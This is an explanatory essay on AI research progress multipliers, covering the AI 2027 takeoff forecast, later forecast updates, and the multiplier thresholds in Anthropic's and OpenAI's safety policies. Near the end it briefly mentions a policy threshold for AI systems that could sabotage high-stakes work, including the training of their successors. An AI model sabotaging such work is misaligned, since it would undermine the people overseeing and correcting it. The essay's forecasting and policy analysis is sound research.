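# AI research progress multipliers as a measure of AI takeoff

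## What an AI research progress multiplier measures

An AI research progress multiplier is the rate at which AI research advances with help from AI systems, divided by the rate at which it would advance without them. At a multiplier of 3, one month of AI-assisted research yields as much progress as three months of unassisted human work. Forecasters use the multiplier to describe how quickly AI might come to improve itself, and some AI companies have written it into their safety policies. It is hard to measure because "AI research" covers several quantities that speed up by different amounts, and because nobody can observe the rate without AI now that every leading developer uses it.

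Interest in the multiplier comes from the idea of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, partly by speeding up its own development. AI systems that are good at research help build better systems, which are better at research in turn. But ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, so this loop can accelerate or fade. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, measures takeoff from when an AI can do the work of the best human coder, faster and more cheaply, to when AI is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

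Forecasters can describe takeoff by calendar dates, economic output or the speed of AI research. A forecast of superintelligence in 2028 is hard to check before 2028 and doesn't show how fast AI is progressing now. Economic output tends to lag, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology and a developer may use its best systems for its own research before selling them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives revenue trends some weight, but notes that they change all the time and that it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. Research speed is a more direct indicator, because if AI is accelerating AI research, the change appears inside the laboratories first, perhaps well before customers notice. But research speed is much harder to measure than a date or a sales figure.

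### Algorithms, computing power and people

AI progress has two main sources. Developers train models with more computing power, or compute, and they find better algorithms and training data, which get more capability out of the same compute. The second source is usually called algorithmic progress, though it includes the data. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a stricter definition in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It measures how much more compute developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them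 to the larger scale.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are high and very uncertain. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The uncertainty is partly because gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from more compute. In experiments that the essay discusses, the modern transformer architecture was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. A lab that only trains larger models can therefore seem to have found better algorithms.

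Algorithmic progress has two inputs, researchers' labour and experiment compute. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test their ideas, as distinct from the training compute used for the final model. Experiments need a lot of compute because ideas that look good on small models often fail on large ones. Some ideas, such as training models to reason before they answer, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. AI assistance speeds up the labour but doesn't add any chips in the short run.

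A central disagreement is over how much it helps to speed up labour while compute stays fixed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, approaches this question by comparing imaginary companies. The normal company resembles a future leading lab. The slow company has the same total compute but a fifth of the staff, nobody of above-median ability, and a week to work instead of a year. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects the normal company to match the slow company's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. He argues that a third company, whose staff are all world-class, fifty times as numerous and fifty times as fast, should have at least as large an advantage over the normal company. His best guess is a twentyfold speedup.

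The inference holds only if the two steps are symmetric, and they might not be. For example, a wheat farm would lose most of its crop if it had a hundredth of its usual water, but would hardly benefit from a hundred times more. Greenblatt replies that the field has already varied its compute by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so today's mix of labour and compute is unlikely to be a special point of balance. This is a reasonable answer to the farm example, but it is weaker evidence about researchers fifty times faster than any human, because no lab has had them.

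Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was an early model of AI speeding up its own research. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As AI takes over tasks, research gets more input, algorithms improve faster and effective compute rises, which lets AI take over more tasks. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

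### Three multipliers in one lab

AI can speed up researchers' work, which speeds up progress in algorithms and then in model capabilities, but the speedup usually shrinks at each stage. Researcher uplift is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. The software progress multiplier, which AI 2027 uses, is the speedup in algorithms and data with compute held fixed. The overall progress multiplier is the speedup in model capabilities as a whole, which also depend on growth in training compute.

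Without AI, a hypothetical lab would make its algorithms four times as efficient and double its training compute each year. Its effective compute would grow eightfold a year, which is three doublings, two from algorithms and one from training compute. If AI tools had the same effect as making everyone on staff work four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be only twice as fast, at four doublings a year, because experiments would still have to wait for the same chips. Training compute would still double once a year, because faster research doesn't speed up the construction of data centres. Effective compute would therefore double five times a year instead of three.

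On the same day, the lab has a researcher uplift of 4, a software progress multiplier of 2 and an overall progress multiplier of 1.67. The overall multiplier compares doublings of effective compute per year, which rise from three to five as annual growth goes from eightfold to 32-fold. Dividing 32 by 8 would give a misleading 4. These numbers are made up, but they are close to Greenblatt's estimates in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a model from the AI company Anthropic. Greenblatt estimates that an uplift of 4 would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster and overall progress 1.75 times faster.

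### Four notions of uplift

People who say AI makes them ten times more productive may be making different comparisons. Greenblatt distinguishes four in the same Redwood Research essay.

Serial labour acceleration, another name for researcher uplift as defined above, is the factor at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having everyone work that much faster without them. A tenfold acceleration would be enormous, because it applies to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold acceleration to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

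Parallel labour acceleration measures AI's contribution in headcount instead of speed. It is how many times larger the company would have to be to do as well without AI, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the present staff. Ten times as many people get much less than ten times as much work done, because some steps have to follow one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of design and testing.

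Greenblatt and Lifland put rough numbers on this penalty in their thought experiment. They raise the growth in headcount to the power 0.7 when a company expands from 800 to 4,000 people, and to the power 0.3 when it expands from 4,000 to 200,000. A tenfold increase in headcount would multiply effective labour by about five with the first exponent, but only by two with the second.

Speedup on current work is the time last week's tasks would have taken without AI, divided by the time they took with it. A tenfold figure is much easier to reach on this measure because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish in 40 hours a list of tasks that would have taken 400 by hand. Without AI, she would have done only the most valuable 40 hours' worth. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples of code that his colleagues now generate but would not have written by hand,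 including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

For this reason, METR's (2026) survey of AI use asked about the value of people's work separately from its speed. METR expects speed figures to be higher than value figures, although speed figures can also miss high-value work that only AI makes possible.

Greenblatt's remaining notion is the fraction of work done by AI. Its closest equivalent to a tenfold figure is a claim that AI does 90% of the work. The meaning of that claim depends heavily on the unit of work. If the unit is lines of code, the claim leaves out everything researchers do besides coding, and it is unclear how to count the hours they spend gathering enough context to instruct the AI. Greenblatt considers the 90% claim far weaker than a claim of tenfold serial acceleration, and finds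 it hard to convert one into the other.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why a large speedup on part of a job may speed up the whole job only a little. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if half of a 100-hour job goes ten times faster, that half takes 5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the whole job takes 55 hours and goes 1.82 times faster. A hundredfold speedup on the same half raises the figure only to 1.98, and no speedup on that half can raise it past 2, because the other half is a bottleneck that still takes 50 hours.

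Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly argue that an AI that made coding about a hundred times faster would speed up research as a whole far less, because experiments would still have to run and people would still have to discuss the results. But they reject the law as a hard limit on AI research, since it assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. For example, progress could more than double if an AI chose much better experiments, even if running them took half of researchers' time and the AI did nothing to speed that up.

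Researchers can also do more of whatever has become faster. Kwa's simplest model represents this with the Cobb-Douglas production function from economics, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. If coding is half of the job and becomes ten times faster, the researcher becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as productive in this model, compared with 1.82 times under Amdahl's law. The figures differ only because the two models make different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for researchers' other work. Nobody has measured this substitution well for AI research.

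### Two baselines

Every multiplier also needs a baseline, which can be a past period, such as the year before, or a hypothetical present in which the same lab has the same chips but no AI assistance. The hypothetical present isolates what AI contributes, but it has to be estimated because there are no records of it. Records do exist for a past period, but the comparison then includes everything else that has changed since.

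To see the difference, suppose the invented lab made its three doublings last year without AI help. This year it has the AI tools described above. It has also opened a new data centre, so its training compute grows fourfold instead of twofold.

| Doublings a year | Algorithms | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| This year, imagined without AI | 2 | 2 | 4 |
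| This year, with AI | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Against last year, progress has doubled. Against the imagined present it is 1.5 times faster, and the remainder is the data centre's doing.

Experiment compute can widen the gap much further. Kwa considers a lab whose compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. On his assumptions, the lab's research would go 5.1 times as fast as at the start. AI would account for a factor of 2 and the extra compute for a factor of about 2.5.

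New methods can also speed up progress relative to the past. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speedup in three of four capability measures when it compared them with a straight trend from 2023 onward. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had their own trend, roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. This is an acceleration relative to the past, whether or not AI helped researchers find the method.

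A past baseline can also understate AI's contribution if progress would have slowed this year without AI. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in Cotra's summary, that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before. Because of these problems with past baselines, that ratio alone does not show how much of the change AI caused, and METR had to judge this on other evidence.

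When the baseline is imagined, it is hard to decide what "without AI" rules out. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and researchers run their experiments on AI models. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow both uses in their no-AI case, and exclude only AI help with improving the training process or with choosing and carrying out experiments. They also set the size of the human workforce by projecting past hiring trends rather than using a company's real headcount. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off the people AI had made redundant, because the imagined lab without AI would have hardly anyone left to do the research.

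## The AI 2027 forecast and its multipliers from 5 to 2,000

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027 that follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain. The numbers behind its second half come from a takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who assign a multiplier to each of four levels of AI ability and use the multipliers to estimate how long takeoff would last.

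The AI 2027 multiplier compares two versions of the leading AI project. One uses AI as normal to speed up algorithmic progress, and the other can't use any AI newer than 2024. The multiplier is the number N for which N weeks of algorithmic progress in the restricted project equal one week in the normal one. Neither project may scale up its compute significantly, so this is a software progress multiplier.

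The multiplier accounts for the limited supply of chips for experiments, but not for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland include that effect in a separate estimate, the human-only time. This is how long a fixed human workforce with a fixed stock of chips would need to get from one milestone to the next without using the new AI.

### The four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Software progress multiplier | Human-only years to next milestone | Median calendar years to next milestone |
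|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder, faster and cheaply | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

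The full definitions are stricter. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for research as a whole, including the choice of experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, this AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

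The estimate of four human-only years from coder to researcher combines several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of the research, and a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which would take humans about two years to build. The other 60% covers cases in which the missing skills require a scientific advance or much more training compute, which would take about five years.

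The 19-year figure assumes that about ten years of research at the 2025 pace lead to an AI as good as the median researcher, and that five more lead to a superhuman one. Cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5 over those five years. A jump twice as large requires that factor squared, or 2.25, so the total has to rise from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more. If the five years were ten, the result would be 60 years instead of 19. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million, though AI 2027 says the upper end is probably too high.

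### How a hundredfold speedup in coding becomes 5

A superhuman coder runs experiments, while human scientists still choose most of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding gets about a hundred times faster, given the coder's speed, quality and number of copies. Research as a whole speeds up far less because of the remaining bottlenecks.

Most of the estimated gain comes from using the same chips better. At present, giving a company's most valuable team all of the company's compute instead of a fifth would make the team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while people wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast. AI 2027 estimates that concentrating compute in this way would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It also includes factors of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, 1.2 to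 2 for wasting less compute on bugs and on runs that someone should have stopped, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. A factor of 0.8 to 1 accounts for blind spots that all copies of the same AI would share.

Together these give a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and the authors settled on 5. The coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which was a reason to go higher. But the same method gave the superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of 417, which they considered implausibly high.

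### What the surveys contributed to the 25

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied more on surveys. They start with an imaginary company in which everyone works 30 times as fast with the same chips, so that each person has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own time. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of the current rate. The authors lowered this to 40%, because research at leading labs depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and so a speedup of nearly 8, but this is a small error compared with the uncertainty in the poll.)

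The AI 2027 forecast then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends of the authors, all current or former OpenAI or Google DeepMind employees. The median respondent thought that a company of people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of people as good as its median one. A real company is somewhere in between, so the forecast uses the square root of 6.25. It then cuts the product roughly in half because copies of one AI would be less diverse than human staff. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

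Their other estimate uses a separate survey from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. The employees estimated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get a software multiplier, because they attribute about half of current progress to training compute. They then multiply by 2.5 for quality and get 24.

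The estimates of 26 and 24 both contain the same 2.5 from the same eight people, so they aren't independent. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than the AI 2027 forecast suggests. The March 2024 respondents also separately estimated the gains from better debugging, smaller experiments and other improvements, and those answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. This suggests that figures are too high when they come from multiplying separate speedups, which is the only method used to get the 5 for the superhuman coder.

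The two largest multipliers, 250 and 2,000, extrapolate from the survey of eight people beyond the human range. Respondents thought that a company of the best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones through better choice of experiments (research taste) alone. The forecast places a superintelligent AI researcher two such jumps above the superhuman one, so it multiplies the superhuman researcher's 25 by about ten to get 250. The same reasoning would add a factor of about 18 for artificial superintelligence, but the forecast uses 8 to account for expected diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

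### From human-only years to calendar time

In the simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially with progress between milestones. If *x* is the share of the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher that the company has already crossed, the multiplier is 5 × 5^*x*. It starts at 5, reaches 11.2 halfway and ends at 25. Each small piece of progress takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up all the pieces of a four-year gap gives

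4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 calendar years,

or a little under five months. The first human-only year of work takes 2.0 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6.

The published median is lower, at 0.3 years, because 15% of cases have no gap, so the median of all cases is at about the 41st percentile of the cases with a gap. Given the forecast's 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 human-only years, that percentile is about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years. The same formula gives 0.30 calendar years for 19 human-only years and 0.16 for 95, which match the published medians for the later steps.

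Because the early part of the gap takes the most calendar time to cross, the result depends heavily on the starting multiplier. If a superhuman coder sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5, crossing the four-year gap would take seven and a half months instead of five.

Assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. This range is too narrow, because they didn't have time to model uncertainty in the multipliers. Four professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave a longer median than theirs for the step from coder to researcher, 0.55 years. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They regard this as unavoidable, since there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

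### The multiplier in 2025

The scenario's website also gave multipliers of 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025 and 1.30 for December 2025. In late 2024 the authors surveyed four researchers at leading AI companies, who estimated that AI was making algorithmic progress at their companies about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Five answers in a later list, from November 2024 to March 2025, ranged from just over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2.

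The authors thought even these answers were probably too high. At least two respondents seemed to have confused faster labour with faster progress. The baselines also differed. The survey compared the present with the AI of 2022, the website used 2023, and the takeoff forecast allowed the use of 2024 AI. These differences are small while AI provides little speedup, but they make figures such as 1.05 and 1.2 hard to compare.

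Some readers objected that the true multiplier was already closer to 2, partly because METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI could complete had begun to double about every four months instead of every seven. They took this as a sign that AI was speeding up research. The authors replied that the shift to reasoning models was a more likely cause.

### Objections to the method

Apart from Amdahl's law, the most common objection is that AI progress depends much more on compute than on researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who reject Amdahl's law as a hard limit, agree that compute is important and say their estimates allow for it. They also cite the survey result of 6.25, which assumes a fixed compute budget, and the very high pay of top researchers. The pay is decent evidence that companies think talent matters even when chips are scarce, but it only concerns differences among humans.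 The survey result is already an input to the forecast, so it isn't independent support.

Researchers also disagree about diminishing returns to AI research. Economists of AI often use a parameter *r*, the number of times AI research ability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of ability comes faster than the last, even without new chips, if *r* is above 1, but the doublings slow down and takeoff fades if *r* is below 1. The forecast implies an *r* of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by the time of the forecast. Erdil and Barnett, whose argument accompanied an Epoch AI model, think *r* is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiment compute and data. They expect software improvements alone to raise efficiency less than tenfold before the process slows.

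Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old models. They would also ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match new models, which could be a far larger number. Their analogy is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the best computer programs. This is a good reason to think that efficiency measurements understate progress, but it doesn't support any particular value of *r*. Their own value of 4 comes from their guess that it would take five years of human-only research to get from the median to the superhuman researcher. A guess of ten years would have given about 2.3.

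The step to general superintelligence depends on a different assumption, which is that an AI with extreme skill at AI research would transfer much of that skill to other fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this, and estimate that extending the skill to every cognitive task is about half as big a jump as going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with longer timelines usually dispute this step. They argue that AI companies would still have to collect data in other fields, and that faster AI research might not speed this up much. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, without claiming to have studied it closely, and points out that evidence of faster AI research can't rule it out.

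The definition is also hard to apply to the largest multipliers, because AI might eventually make discoveries that humans would never make on their own, and the multiplier for those would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they don't know how to handle this. They suggest reading the scenario's later figure of 1,000,000 as a loose average across fields, with a multiplier of 1,000 in some, much higher in others and infinite in others. They add that the story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

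### The AI Futures Model and its updates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a new model of AI timelines and takeoff. The earlier forecast used estimates based on judgment for the multiplier at each milestone. The new model calculates the multiplier from coding labour, research taste and experiment compute. It also accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for growth in the company's compute during takeoff. Its starting milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.

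With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the corresponding AI 2027 timelines model. About two of those years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. In the old timelines model, a permanent twofold speedup in research kept software efficiency growing twice as fast forever, which ignores diminishing returns. The old model also had a bug in how it raised the multiplier between the present and the superhuman coder. Modelling experiment compute accounted for about one more year of the difference.

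The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the previous one if better research taste were the only source of progress. But the uncertainty was large. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations were at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

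The estimate for the present also fell. Lifland's median software progress multiplier was 1.1, compared with the 1.30 that AI 2027 had given for December 2025. The model's median for coding was higher, with AI as useful as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The two medians described the same labs at about the same time, but they differed because coding is only one input to algorithmic progress, and adding engineers helps less than making the existing ones faster.

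The model predicted when coding would be fully automated by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) criticised this choice. A single parameter, which sets whether doublings of the time horizon get easier as it grows, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper argued that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and that even rough estimates of how much AI helps people would give a narrower range.

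AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median dates about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. In a simplified version of the method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

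The starting value of 2 was a judgment. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and also considered a survey of Anthropic staff with a geometric mean of 4. The forecasters' overall medians for the Automated Coder still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They also began to model the time a company needs to retrain its AI before new algorithms take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

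*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%. The software progress multiplier was further behind than most of the other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of what it was when the scenario began.

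The present-day estimate rose sharply in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They based this on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and it would put events five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

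The 1.7 is an overall progress multiplier, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5 or 25 in the original forecast. If about half of progress comes from training compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, an overall multiplier of 1.7 requires a software progress multiplier of about 2.4, roughly half the 5 they expected from a superhuman coder.

The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved to February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date was later. They all now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, but they haven't reached a firm conclusion about why their model was so far off.

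## Multipliers as thresholds in company safety policies

Some AI companies use multipliers as thresholds in their safety policies, calling for stronger protections once progress reaches a certain speed. These policies follow an approach that dates from 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the approach with METR, argues that a company has a reason to work urgently on protections if it declares in advance that a level of capability is unsafe without them.

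A company can test each new model for most dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons. The speed of progress is harder to check because it concerns the company's research over many months, during which the company's staff, chips and methods also change.

### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

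Models can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automating research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

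This is a threshold on the overall progress multiplier. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If compute still grows only threefold, the remaining factor of 27 has to come from better algorithms. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, so an overall multiplier of 2 would require a software progress multiplier of 3. Researcher uplift would probably have to be higher still, and Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

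The rate has to be double each of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. The policy sets no minimum duration for the acceleration itself, and an expected doubling is enough. This allows Anthropic to act early, but it also makes the decision depend more on Anthropic's judgment.

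### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels: the ability to automate entry-level research and the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling. By February 2026 it was having trouble ruling out that its models had crossed the threshold it called AI R&D-4. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged in its notes on the policy that such judgments had become more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

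Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new text described the acceleration as AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities and called the change a clarification. In the first example of the invented lab, AI tools gave a researcher uplift of 4 but an overall progress multiplier of only 1.67. That lab would easily have met the threshold if it applied to researcher productivity, but not if it applied to progress in capabilities.

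The July text also changes the baseline from the average rate of progress between 2018 and 2024 to the fastest extended rate before AI contributed significantly to research. The new baseline is stricter if progress sped up for reasons other than AI assistance, as it probably did when reasoning models arrived. Under the old baseline, Anthropic could have measured a doubling that was mostly due to a new training method, and would have had to rely on attribution alone to exclude it. But anyone can look up fixed years, while the new baseline requires Anthropic to decide when AI's contribution became significant. Choosing a later date may bring faster progress into the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

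Anthropic made the July revision after discussing a case in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. The multiplier against an imagined present without AI could then be well above 2, even though progress is no faster than in the past. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because if other factors kept holding progress back as AI pushed it forward, one could expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating. This fits its stated aim of detecting the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI ever faster. It also means that a company could depend on AI for most of its progress without meeting this part of the threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold, which doesn't require acceleration, for AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, including the training of their successors. Anthropic concedes that the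 research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What follows from crossing it

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous goals and publish reports on the risks. It also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them.

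Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry standards if its competitors don't. Its previous policy promised to reduce its risks to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the research threshold, so the definition of a doubling partly determines when these promises apply. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must also get an outside review if it removes so much from a public risk report that readers can't assess its conclusions.

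These details now matter in practice because METR has measured roughly a doubling at Anthropic and, according to Cotra, the company said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. This level requires stronger security controls.

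The High level measures AI's contribution in extra people, so it is closer to parallel labour acceleration than to a progress multiplier. Giving each researcher one assistant would at most double the research staff. With the milder of Greenblatt and Lifland's two exponents, 0.7, doubling the headcount multiplies effective labour by about 1.6, and algorithmic progress would speed up by less than that. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

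OpenAI's Critical level is for fully automated AI research and has two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. That is a fast baseline, since both were early reasoning models and researchers were probably still finding the easy gains from a new method.

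OpenAI's lagging indicator corresponds to an overall progress multiplier of 5, compared with 2 for Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's response is also stronger, as it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to respond. That estimate is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old speed produces 35 months of progress. If it means three, the total is 15 months. The leading indicator could require OpenAI to act sooner, but only if the company recognised that it had a superhuman research scientist.

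The same critique objects that OpenAI has neither a definition of a generational improvement nor a way to compare releases. This seems the more serious problem, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call a new generation. The critique proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months. Using an outside judge would also help with the critique's complaint that OpenAI had no external evaluators for self-improvement when it assessed GPT-5.5. But time horizon has its own definitional problems, as METR's criticism of the AI Futures Model showed, and it measures what an AI can do rather than how fast research is progressing.

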